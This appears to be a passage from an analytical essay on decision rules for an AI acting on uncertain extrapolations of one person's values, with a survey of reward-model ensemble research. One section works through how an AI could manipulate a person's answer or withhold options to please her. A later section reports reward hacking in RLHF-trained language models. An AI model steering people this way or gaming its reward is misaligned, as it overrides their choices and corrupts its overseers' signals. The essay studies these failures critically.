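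Chang's account counts against both rules. Weights would put A, B and C in a definite order even though they may not have one. According to Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she holds that forcing a ranking on such options distorts our values. The permissive rule leaves them unranked but lets the AI toss a coin between them. Chang accepts a coin toss when the options are incomparable or the chooser is uncertain. In a hard choice, she accepts one only for an outside reason, such as a shortage of time.

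If she is right, asking Ana still has value when the AI can predict her answer. Suppose a commitment adds m units to whichever life she commits to. At p = 0.05, asking is then worth 0.35 + m instead of 0.35. Even an AI that knew for certain that she would choose research would have a reason to ask, because its prediction would not commit her to research. If it sent her to the same laboratory without asking, she would lose the m units that her own commitment would have added.

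Whether people can make options better in this way is controversial. Someone who has committed to a life may sound the same as someone who is only rationalising a choice she can't undo. But a designer can accept the weaker claim that it matters to Ana to decide such things herself. If so, sending her abroad without asking her has a downside that may be missing from every column for the jobs.

Either way, the AI has to recognise which choices are hard. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't do this because they are built to optimise. An agent that adds up weighted objectives always finds a ranking, and one that only rules out options which are worse in every respect can't tell a hard choice from an easy one. In Wang's example, the choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and the second agent can't rule out the cake because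 it is better in one respect. In Ana's case, an AI that asked whenever her extrapolations disagreed would waste her time by asking about a job scoring 10, 10 and -0.01.

Wang agrees with Chang that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning any new facts. An AI acting alone would have to change its own objectives to resolve such a choice, and Wang thinks the benefits and drawbacks of giving it that power are unclear. Wang also finds Chang's argument incomplete, because Chang doesn't specify what kind of AI it concerns or what goes wrong when a machine fails to notice that a choice is hard. Wang doesn't think an AI can refer every hard choice to a person, because in many settings nobody is available to decide.

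### Steering the answer

An AI that weights the idealizations has different reasons to influence a person's answer under the two accounts of what that answer does. Suppose the AI can lower the chance that Ana answers "family" from 1/3 to 1/5 by showing her photographs of the laboratory just before it asks.

If the AI counts whichever extrapolation Ana picks as the right one, an answer of "research" leads to a score of 10 and an answer of "family" to a score of 6. Showing her the photographs then raises its expected score from 8.67 to 9.2. If the AI instead treats one extrapolation as already right, the photographs can only make her answer less reliable. In about 13% of cases she will say "research" when extrapolation 3 is right, and each of those mistakes lowers the score by 7, so the expected score falls from 8.67 to 7.73. The AI therefore has a motive to manipulate Ana if it thinks her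 answer creates her values, but not if it is trying to find values she already has. That motive also depends on the common scale, because it comes from the best research option scoring higher than the best family one.

Chang could reply that a choice someone has been manipulated into is not a commitment. This seems right, but the AI would then need a test for manipulation that doesn't rely on what Ana says afterwards. Even an honest AI has to present information in some order, and the order may affect her answer.

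The strict rule forbids an AI from talking Ana out of the family extrapolation to make C available, because a plan to do that and then send her abroad still scores -1 on extrapolation 3. This works only if the AI applies the rule to what it says as well as what it does, and uses the extrapolations it had before the conversation. If it treats talking as harmless and updates its list afterwards, it can remove an objection by persuading her to stop holding it. The rule does allow it to steer her towards the jobs near home, since they beat doing nothing on every extrapolation.

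An AI can also steer someone by choosing what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare an AI that proposes the best option it can find with a "corporate" one that proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. If Ana judges each proposal correctly against her present job, she is certain to accept A or B and accepts C with probability 2/3. The corporate AI therefore never proposes C, although proposing C is worth 6.67 on average and proposing B only 5.33. It could start with D, the flexible job at lower pay, then come back with A and later with B. Ana would agree to every step and might never hear about the laboratory abroad. Benavoli and colleagues note that companies that charge for use profit from frequent conversations.

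## Can plausibility and agreement be combined in one rule?

With equal weights, the weighted rule sends Ana abroad even though an extrapolation of her values with a third of the weight counts against the move. The strict agreement rule would block the move because of an extrapolation that hardly anyone finds credible. Several rules use both plausibility and agreement to avoid these extremes. Most come from work on uncertain beliefs, so applying them to Ana means treating which extrapolation is right as the uncertain fact.

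### A higher standard for yes than for no

Yudkowsky's cheesecake case rests on the general rule that spread and distance should weaken "do this" faster than they weaken "don't". In that case, an 80% chance that our distant selves will prize cheesecake was enough to justify protecting the existing cheesecakes but not supplying more.

He gives no formula, but we can turn the idea into an algorithm for one person. For each act, the AI adds up the plausibility weights of the extrapolations that rank the act above the baseline. It brings about something new only if the total reaches a high threshold, say 0.9, but it prevents a loss if the total reaches a lower one, say 0.3. The 80% in the cheesecake case is enough for preventing a loss but not for bringing about something new.

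Averaging doesn't produce this result. Suppose that filling people's lives with cheesecake scores 1,000 if the distant selves prize it and -100 if they don't, and that protecting the existing cheesecakes scores 100 or -1. The averages are 780 and 79.8, so both policies pass the weighted rule and the first ranks higher. The asymmetry has to come from distrust of the extrapolation. A natural reason for the asymmetry is that a mistaken instruction can reshape people's lives before anyone notices, while a mistaken warning usually leaves their lives unchanged and lets them think again.

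With equal weights, the idealizations that favor going abroad have two thirds of the weight. That isn't enough for Ana's AI to send her. But if the laboratory is about to give the post to someone else, it is enough for the AI to ask the laboratory to wait, which the strict rule forbade.

Problems arise when an act is hard to classify. Suppose Ana has bought her own ticket abroad. Extrapolation 3 has a weight of 1/3, which passes the lower threshold, so the AI may cancel the ticket to prevent a loss. Extrapolations 1 and 2 support stopping anyone from cancelling it, and they pass the same threshold. Opposite interventions can both pass whenever the lower threshold is a half or less. Yudkowsky would require more consensus for steering towards a narrow slice of the possible futures than for ruling one out. But if Ana has only two offers left, ruling out one is the same as choosing the other.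 A designer could let the lower threshold trigger only warnings and delays, so the AI would tell Ana about the objection and leave her ticket alone.

This rule uses weights but not scores, so it doesn't need a common scale, and an extrapolation with a tiny weight can't stop the AI from acting. Near-copies still matter, because if the AI gives equal weight to every extrapolation and finds three versions of the family view, support for going abroad falls from 2/3 to 2/5. Distinguishing acting from preventing also raises the same difficulties as choosing a baseline.

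### Dropping the implausible extrapolations

A designer could instead have the AI drop every extrapolation with a weight below some cut-off and still require agreement among the rest. With a cut-off of 0.10, the AI may send Ana abroad if extrapolation 3 has a weight of 0.05, because only the two research extrapolations remain. If the weight is 0.15, extrapolation 3 stays on the list and blocks the move.

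The same jump happens between 0.099 and 0.101. The weighted rule switches where the two best options are worth the same. But here, at p = 0.1, going abroad has a weighted value of 8.9 and the research post near home has 5.45, so a tiny change in p makes the AI give up about three and a half units.

A cut-off also removes extrapolations regardless of how much is at stake on them. Suppose extrapolation 3 has a weight of 5%, and a fourth, on which living far from her father would be a catastrophe for Ana, has a weight of 1%.

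| Option | Extrapolation 1 (47%) | Extrapolation 2 (47%) | Extrapolation 3 (5%) | Extrapolation 4 (1%) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: flexible job near family | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4.53 |
| B: research post near family | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.42 |
| C: research abroad | 10 | 10 | -1 | -1,000 | -0.65 |

A compromise between two rules can require an act that both reject. Here, the strict rule forbids C, and the weighted rule ranks it below doing nothing. The cut-off removes extrapolations 3 and 4, and C beats every other option on both remaining extrapolations. If the AI must also avoid any option that another beats on both, it has to choose C and send Ana abroad.

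Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a threshold of this kind for beliefs in 1982. In their procedure, as Weirich describes it in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, the agent lists every probability assignment that her information doesn't rule out and ranks the assignments by reliability, meaning the quantity and quality of the evidence for each. She drops those below a threshold, which depends on how much risk she is willing to take. She then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility on the remaining assignments is highest, so the last step uses maximin instead of requiring agreement. The procedure amounts to ordinary maximin if she has no relevant information, and to maximizing expected utility if she knows the correct probabilities.

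Hill (2018) points out in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that the procedure needs only a ranking by reliability. A designer who used it for Ana would have to say that extrapolation 3 has weaker support than the other two, and how far down the list the AI should go, but wouldn't have to choose between precise weights such as 0.05 and 0.15. Where to stop is still a judgment, and going one step further down the list can change what the AI does.

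Weirich distinguishes the procedure's risk of dropping the correct assignment from its risk of a bad outcome. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the agent decide how much of the first risk to take but require caution about the second. In the catastrophe example, the harm comes from the first risk, and no amount of caution about the remaining extrapolations can make up for it.

Weirich also notes that the maximin step's answer can depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If Ana's AI treats its three original extrapolations as one uncertain account of her, the only score for going abroad is the average, 6.33, and she goes. If it keeps them separate, the worst score for going abroad is -1, and she stays. Weirich prefers a rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one assignment in the set. This resembles Levi's test.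 Weirich addresses the worry about risk by counting the risk itself as part of each outcome. For Ana, that would mean lowering C's score in every column if acting on such thin evidence is itself bad for her. The AI would then need to estimate how much she minds the risk, which might also differ between extrapolations.

### Keeping a fixed share of the weight

A fixed cut-off of 10% fails on a long list. Eleven extrapolations with equal weights get about 9% each, so the rule drops them all. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid this by applying the cut-off to the total probability. They describe an idealized agent that learns from rewards and is unsure how the world works. It ranks its models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest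 expected reward in the worst of those models.

With β = 0.9, this gives nearly the same results for Ana as the 10% cut-off. At p = 0.05, the two research extrapolations cover 0.95 of the weight, so the AI stops there and sends her abroad. At p = 0.15, they cover only 0.85, so the AI adds extrapolation 3 and, using maximin, chooses the research post near home. A designer who wanted agreement instead of maximin could apply the strict rule to the same list, which would allow A as well.

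The method also handles some near-copies better. Suppose the family view has a weight of 0.15 and the AI splits it into two versions with 0.075 each. A fixed 10% cut-off drops both and lets Ana go abroad. The cumulative method must keep one version to get past 0.9, so the objection stands. In general, splitting a view with a weight of at least 1 - β can't remove it completely. But splitting the other views can bring in a view that the method would have dropped. If the AI divides each research view into ten versions with a weight of 0.0475 each, a family view with a weight of 0.05 comes first on the list and blocks the move.

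Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor, who may be a human. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

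Suppose Ana is the mentor, the three extrapolations have equal weights, and the AI is sure that she would choose to go abroad. The AI's own cautious choice, B, has a worst score of 5. If the AI draws a research extrapolation, her choice is worth 10, so it lets her decide as long as the margin is below 5. If it draws the family one, her choice is worth -1, so it decides for itself. With a margin below 5, it therefore lets her decide two times in three, whereas neither agreement rule gave it any reason to consult her. The drawback is that the AI defers mainly when it expects her to be bolder than it would be. If it were sure that she would take the flexible job (A), it could defer only after drawing extrapolation 3, and only if the margin was below 1.

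Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any kind of event in a class the designers fix in advance, the designers can set β high enough that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it. The designers don't need to be able to define the event they are worried about. This result gives them a reason to choose a high β, whereas the 10% in a simple cut-off is arbitrary.

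These guarantees depend on assumptions that may fail for Ana. One of the agent's models must be the true one, and one of its mentor models must describe the mentor correctly. If Ana's values are under-defined, no extrapolation is the true one. The agent also observes its reward at every step to learn which models are wrong. Ana might tell her AI how she feels after a year abroad, but nobody can tell it how her idealized self would score that year. The calculations aren't feasible in the general setting, and a very high β leads back towards paralysis. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

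### A range of weights

The AI could also keep all the extrapolations but weight them less exactly, using a range for p instead of a single value. It would act if one option had the highest weighted value at every point in the range. Here are the weighted values for Ana's options, with extrapolations 1 and 2 sharing the remaining weight equally.

| Option | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
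|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flexible job near family | 4.8 | 4.95 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| B: research post near family | 5.4 | 5.35 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| C: research abroad | 7.8 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

C wins for every p from 0.2 to 0.4, so an AI with that range sends Ana abroad. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, each of the three jobs wins somewhere, but none wins throughout. To tell whether one job wins throughout a range, the AI only has to check the two ends, because each weighted value changes linearly with p.

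Both original rules are special cases. Narrowing the range to a single number gives the weighted rule, and widening it to include every possible set of weights gives the agreement ordering. A designer can therefore move gradually from one rule to the other.

This rule partly answers the complaint that exact weights are arbitrary, but the designer also has to allow for uncertainty in every other number. If the split between the two research extrapolations is uncertain too, B can tie with C at p = 0.4, so the range for p has to end a little lower. Uncertainty about the units matters more, and can easily overturn a result that looked safe. If extrapolation 3 might have up to twice as much at stake as the table of scores shows, C wins throughout the range only if the range for p ends below 3/11, or about 0.27.

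Using a range of weights can also limit fanaticism. Under the weighted rule, the AI gave away everything Ana owned because of a huge gain on an extrapolation with a weight of 1%. If the AI can only say that this weight is between 0 and 2%, the gift isn't the best option at every weight in the range, because at 0 it is worse than doing nothing. The same range leaves the AI undecided about a move abroad that scores -1,000 on the unlikely extrapolation. The research post near home, which scores 0 on that extrapolation, still beats doing nothing unless that extrapolation has all the weight.

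Ana's two successive offers, the field season and the care leave, cause less trouble for this rule than for the strict one. An AI that takes any offer worth more than nothing throughout its range refuses both only if the range covers 0.4 to 0.6. However narrow the range, someone who knew it could still design a pair of offers with a smaller guaranteed gain that the AI would refuse. Elga's objection still applies in principle, but the AI can lose less this way when the range is narrower.

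If no option is best throughout the range, the range alone doesn't determine which job the AI should get her. From 0.3 to 0.6, A, B and C each beat doing nothing at every point, so a rule that only requires an improvement on the baseline would allow any of them, while a rule that requires a clear winner would allow none.

### Raising the standard with the stakes

Using a single range for every decision makes the AI as cautious about a weekend as about a decade. The economist and philosopher Brian Hill has developed a family of rules that require more confidence in a belief before it can affect a decision with higher stakes. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) introduced the approach for probability judgments that the decision maker isn't sure of. She has a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next, instead of a single set. A larger set supports fewer conclusions, but she can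 hold them with more confidence. A function then assigns larger sets to decisions with higher stakes.

Hill discusses a maximin version of this scheme and a unanimity version, in which one option beats another only if its expected utility is higher under every member of the assigned set. We can adapt the unanimity version to Ana by giving the AI a range of 0.3 to 0.4 for p in small decisions and 0.05 to 0.95 in very large ones. Suppose a month-long visit to the laboratory abroad is worth 1/120 of the full decade on each extrapolation. The visit and the decade then both have a positive weighted value when p is below 10/11. The AI books the visit, because the whole range for small decisions is below 10/11. It has no preference between the decade abroad and doing nothing, because the range for very large decisions extends above 10/11. The strict rule would have blocked both the visit and the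 decade.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, defends this pattern with an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone who has seen 15 draws, nine of them black, might accept a small bet that is favourable if more than 40% of the balls are black, yet be unable to decide about the same bet with the stakes multiplied by 100,000. Standard theories of incomplete preferences don't allow this, because the independence axiom requires her to treat the two bets alike. Hill keeps independence only for cases where the person has a definite preference, and weakens transitivity in the same way.

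The weaker transitivity could let an AI reach by small steps an outcome it would not approve all at once. Hill notes that she may prefer each slightly larger bet to the one before it, up to the largest, without preferring the largest bet to no bet. In the same way, Ana's AI could extend her month abroad by another month, 119 times. Each extension is small enough to be approved on its own, but together they add up to the decade that the AI would not have approved at the start. A designer could have the AI measure the stakes of the whole series, but when the first decision comes up, the AI may not know which later ones belong to the series.

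Measuring the stakes is harder still. Hill doesn't commit to one measure and treats different measures as giving different decision models. In his theory the person's utilities determine the stakes, and he assumes that she is fully confident of them, but Ana's extrapolations disagree about her utilities. Going abroad differs from doing nothing by 10 units on the research extrapolations and by one unit on the family one. If the AI measures the stakes by the largest difference on any extrapolation, this is a major decision. If it measures them by the largest possible loss, only one unit is at stake, and the AI might use its narrow range and send her. Both measures compare units across columns, so the rule needs a common scale before it compares any options.

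Hill shows that such rules don't expose people to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But the rules don't require a person to offer the same odds whatever the size of the bet. For example, if she knows only that at least 10 of 100 balls are black and at least 20 are white, she might pay well over ten cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the next ball is black, but no more than $100,000 for one that returns $1 million. That seems reasonable, but a person who avoids guaranteed losses can still miss a guaranteed gain. If the field season and the care leave were both major decisions for Ana, the AI would use a wide range for each and might refuse both.

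An article by the Global Network for Advanced Management (2017) describes the approach as a way of using climate assessments, and draws on a paper by Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill. Climate assessments suit the approach because the experts who write them report how confident they are in many findings, as well as how likely an outcome is. A designer has no comparable body of experts on Ana, so the designer would have to decide which claims about Ana deserve high confidence.

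Raising the standard for large decisions frees the AI to handle small ones, but it leaves the largest undecided, and Ana's extrapolations disagree most on those. Doing nothing for ten years is also a large decision. Hill describes two ways to choose when a decision maker lacks enough confidence for the stakes. She can use only the beliefs she holds with enough confidence, like a government that bases its climate policy on scientific certainties alone. Or she can follow her hunches, like an entrepreneur who backs a venture on a gut feeling. If the AI follows a hunch that p = 0.35, it sends Ana abroad. If it uses the first way and compares each option's lowest weighted value as p ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, the values are about 4.6 for A, 5.0 for B and -0.5 for C, so it chooses B, the research post near home.

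### Agreement first, then caution

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, separate these two steps. They give a decision maker two rankings. The first is incomplete and contains only preferences that she can convince others are right. The second is complete and contains the choices she will actually make, which only need to be ones that others can't convince her are wrong. The first ranking puts one option above another if its expected utility is higher under every probability distribution in a set, and the second ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the same set.

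They derive maximin for the second ranking from axioms that link the two rankings. One axiom, Consistency, requires the second ranking to keep every comparison that the first one makes. Another, Default to Certainty, requires the second ranking to put a certain option above an uncertain one unless the first ranking puts the uncertain option at least as high.

We can illustrate the reasoning with Ana's three original extrapolations in place of the distributions. We compare going abroad with an imaginary option that is certain to score s, because it scores s on every extrapolation. If s is -1 or less, going abroad is at least as good on all three, so by Consistency the AI must rank it at least as high. If s is above -1, going abroad is worse on extrapolation 3, so the AI must prefer the certain option. Going abroad is therefore worth the same to the AI as a certain score of -1, the worst score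 it gets on any extrapolation. By the same reasoning, B is worth 5 and A is worth 4, so the AI chooses B.

This rule always gives an answer and doesn't treat doing nothing as special. It therefore avoids both the paralysis of the strict rule and the random choice that the permissive rule allows. It needs no weights if it works directly with the extrapolations. But the argument uses an option worth the same on every extrapolation, and no such option exists without a common scale. The second stage can also override an objection that the strict rule would respect, as maximin did in the case where Ana already lived with her father.

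The two-stage rule also works with ranges of weights. If p lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the first stage chooses C. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the first stage leaves all three jobs unranked, and the second chooses B because its lowest weighted value is 5.2, against 4.95 for A and 3.4 for C. But the rule can be too cautious. If p lies between 0.05 and 0.45, C is the best option over about 95% of the range and leads B by almost two units at the midpoint, yet the second stage still chooses B because B is slightly better than C at the upper end.

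Gilboa and colleagues accept that maximin is extreme and suggest that the second stage could use a smaller set than the first. If the second-stage range were 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the AI would send Ana abroad, but the designer would have to defend the smaller range. If the second stage also has to satisfy independence in full, the smaller set contains only one distribution, and the AI follows the weighted rule. The first stage then makes no difference, because the weighted rule already keeps every comparison on which the extrapolations agree. A rule that follows the extrapolations where they agree and averages them elsewhere is therefore the same as the weighted rule.

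The main choice is how far the second stage should depart from averaging. Many rules lie between averaging and maximin, including averages with a penalty for bad cases. *From Preferences to Choice* (Girlanda, 2014) extends the two-stage model to a decision maker who is considering several ways of completing her ranking, and shows that her attitude towards them affects the final choice. An AI that considered both averaging and maximin for Ana would have two candidates, C and B. It would then need to settle the disagreement between the rules, and could again either weight them or act only where they agree.

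## What have experiments with several learned reward functions shown?

The closest experiments to Ana's case come from machine learning. A system can learn a reward function, which scores the system's behavior, from people's demonstrations or their choices between pairs of outputs. Many reward functions fit the same data, so some researchers have a system learn several and then optimize the average of their scores, the lowest score, or a mixture of the two. Each learned function stands in for one extrapolation of Ana's values, although it estimates people's current judgments rather than what they would want after reflection.

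### Averages with a tail penalty

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, studied an agent that is unsure which reward function is right. The agent draws 2,000 reward functions from a probability distribution, which it may have inferred from a demonstration. It then chooses the plan with the highest value of

λ × (average return) + (1 - λ) × (average return over the worst tail),

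where a plan's return is its total reward and λ is a number from 0 to 1. The tail contains the reward functions on which the plan does worst, up to a fixed share of the probability, such as 5%. The tail average is known in finance as conditional value at risk. With λ = 1 the agent follows the weighted rule, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

Suppose Ana's three extrapolations have equal weights and the tail is the worst third, so each job's tail average is its worst score. Going abroad (C) is then worth 6.33λ - (1 - λ), and the research post near home (B) is worth 5.33λ + 5(1 - λ), so the AI sends her abroad only if λ is above 6/7.

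With λ = 0 this rule resembles maximin, except that a tail average takes plausibility into account. If the family extrapolation has a weight of 5% and the tail covers 20%, C's tail average is 7.25, against 5 for B, so even the most cautious AI sends her abroad. With a 10% tail, C's average falls to 4.5 and she stays. A designer therefore has to justify the size of the tail as well as λ and the weights.

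In one test, a factory could replace a machine's parts or leave them alone. Leaving an ageing machine alone was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. An agent that maximized the average never replaced anything. An agent that considered only the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in younger ones. Agents with intermediate values of λ gave up a little average return for much better results in the worst cases.

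In another test, the agent had to cross a grid of white and red cells after watching one demonstrator, who had walked only on white. It was not told how bad red was. The agent that maximized the average took a short cut through the red cells. With λ = 0, an agent that scored each route by its own return still crossed one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the short cut avoided several of them. At the same λ, the agent avoided red altogether when it scored how much better each route was than the demonstrator's.

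Brown and colleagues compared the methods on the same 2,000 reward functions that their agent had used for planning. The comparison shows that the agent makes the intended trade-off, but not whether the demonstrator's real goal was among the 2,000. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), combined the same objective with gradient-based training and learned the reward functions from preferences between demonstrations. It reported that this approach outperformed other imitation methods when the demonstrations left a lot of doubt about the reward.

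### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Eventually the answers may get worse even as their scores keep rising, because training has begun to exploit errors in the reward model. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

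In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether several reward models would be harder to exploit than one. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labelled the training data. Five much smaller models then learned from the same labels, differing only in their random seed, which set part of their starting state and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

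They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are. Here are those formulas applied to Ana's jobs, with equal weights and half the variance as the penalty.

| Formula | A: flexible job near family | B: research post near family | C: research abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5.33 | 6.33 |
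| Lowest score | 4 | 5 | -1 |
| Average minus half the variance | 4.67 | 5.22 | -7.11 |

In the simplest experiment, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three formulas beat the average result from a single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious formulas did not.

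When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores instead, cautious scoring reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

### Worst scores and agreement

None of these formulas is an agreement rule, because each one, like maximin, ranks every pair of options.

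The variance penalty can even rank an option below doing nothing when the option scores higher on every extrapolation. Suppose C scored 1 on the family extrapolation instead of -1, so that it beat doing nothing on all three. Its average would be 7 and its variance 18, giving a penalized score of -2. C would rank below doing nothing because its other two scores are so much higher than its score of 1.

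*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula that avoids this:

-β log(average of e^(-r/β)),

where r is the score from each reward model and β sets the degree of caution. As β grows, the result approaches the plain average, and as β shrinks towards 0, it approaches the lowest score. An average minus a variance penalty is what remains after dropping the later terms of the full formula. The full formula always rises when any score rises, so it can't reject an option that every reward model prefers. With equal weights, it sends Ana abroad if β is above about 14 and gets her the research post near home if β is lower.

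Taking the lowest score also requires the models to share a zero point, which human comparisons don't provide. If we add 10 to all of one reward model's scores for the answers to a question, it still predicts the same choices between them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless, so they trained their models to keep the sum of each pair of scores close to zero. In Ana's case, adding 10 to the whole family column would change the lowest scores to 0 for doing nothing, 4 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C. The best option under maximin would then be going abroad. The agreement rules and the weighted rule would give the same answers as before, because the differences within each column stay the same.

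Subtracting the baseline's score in each column, as Brown and colleagues did with the demonstrator's return, removes this problem. It also brings worst-case scoring closer to the strict rule, because an option's lowest score is then above 0 exactly when every extrapolation ranks it above the baseline. In the case where Ana already lived with her father, the AI using maximin chose an alternative that the family extrapolation ranked below doing nothing. After the subtraction, that alternative scores 3, 3 and -2, so the AI leaves her where she is, as the strict rule requires. But if several options score above 0 in every column, choosing between them by this method still requires comparing units across columns.

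### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much the differences between reward models matter. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. They did this at three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different copies scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

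The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and had each ensemble pick the best of 64 summaries. With the largest models and plain averaging, a bigger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting language model on 90% of prompts when the five came from different original copies. The figure was 87.3% when they came from the same copy and 85.3% for a typical single model. How the five scores were combined mattered less. Taking the lowest score in the more varied ensemble gave 88.3%, slightly less than averaging, although cautious scoring helped a little with the smallest models.

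However, training a language model on these ensembles still produced reward hacking. On a task that called for helpful answers, about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists. After training, about half were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error. The ensemble did not reveal the problem because its members all rewarded the same habits.

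An agreement rule would not have helped here, because no member objected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about answers similar to those they were trained on, but that training a language model against them can push it toward unfamiliar answers that they all misjudge in the same way. This is a serious problem for an AI that searches widely for options every extrapolation of Ana will approve, because the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find one they approve only because they share an error.

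### How much is a unanimous vote worth?

Several studies from 2026 measure this problem in panels of language models that grade other models' answers. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

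*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and found that together they provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had more strongly correlated errors than different models usually did.

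If an AI had 50 extrapolations of Ana with errors correlated at 0.39, their agreement would count as only about two and a half independent opinions. We don't know what the real correlation would be. But if one language model produced all 50, they would be much like a panel from a single family, and the model could repeat a misunderstanding of her relationship with her father in every run.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge wrongly adds two points for a list. The scores would be the same if lists really were worth two points more. Finding out which is true requires a separate check on quality, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the correct one. If Ana's values are under-defined, there may be no correct answer to compare with.

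### Where the results stand in 2026

Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to maths problems. Picking by the judges' plain average score gave a correct answer on 10% of 120 test problems, picking by their lowest score on 10.8%, and using only the judge that had done best on separate problems on 7.5%. Using five judges was slightly better than using one. The differences between the formulas were too small to show that any of them beat the plain average, but the test had little power to detect such differences because the small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

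Later experiments have supported the early finding that several reward models are better than one, but they have not consistently shown the advantage that Coste and colleagues found for caution. This may be partly because Coste and colleagues used labels from another reward model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human data. All these experiments used small models by the standards of 2026, and Afrin and Shihab warn that nobody has shown that their results extend to the largest models.

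Much of the later work tries to get the benefits of several reward models with less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three separate outputs instead of training three models. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes a merged model, noting that ensembles often take extra computation to train or run. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has a single model estimate its own uncertainty and penalizes uncertain answers. However, parts of one model may share even more errors than separate models do.

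*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also applies worst-case scoring to a method that trains a language model directly on human comparisons. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), however, claims that more conservative training on fixed data can lead to more reward hacking when the model later continues learning from new answers.

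*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also use a tail average, but their tail contains the worst responses according to one reward model. For Ana, that would protect against a job that turns out badly, assuming the AI has understood her values, whereas Brown and colleagues' method protects against the AI having misunderstood them.

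### Disagreement as a sign of a hard choice

In all these experiments the researchers treat disagreement between reward models as a sign of error. In a paper on hard choices that first appeared in April 2025, Wang proposes using the disagreement as information about the choice itself. Wang argues that a single weighted objective can't represent a hard choice, because slightly improving one of two options it scores equally always makes that option the better one, whereas a hard choice stays hard after a small improvement to either option.

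Wang's alternative is an ensemble of reward models that each give the person's aims slightly different weights. The AI prefers one option to another only if every model ranks it higher. Suppose three models for Ana use 0.38, 0.45 and 0.55 for p, the weight on the family extrapolation. The third model ranks A, the flexible job near home, above B, but the first two rank B higher, so the AI has no preference. If A improves by 0.05 units on every extrapolation, the models' rankings still differ. If it improves by 0.3 units, all three rank A higher. The ensemble therefore treats the original A and B as a hard choice, but it doesn't treat every disagreement between the extrapolations as one.

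The arithmetic is the same as for a range of weights, but Wang uses several weights because there may be no correct one. Moral experts could be certain about all the relevant values and still agree that several ways of trading them off are permissible. If so, more data about Ana should leave the ensemble as wide as before. By contrast, a designer who uses a range because she doesn't know the correct weight should expect better evidence to narrow it.

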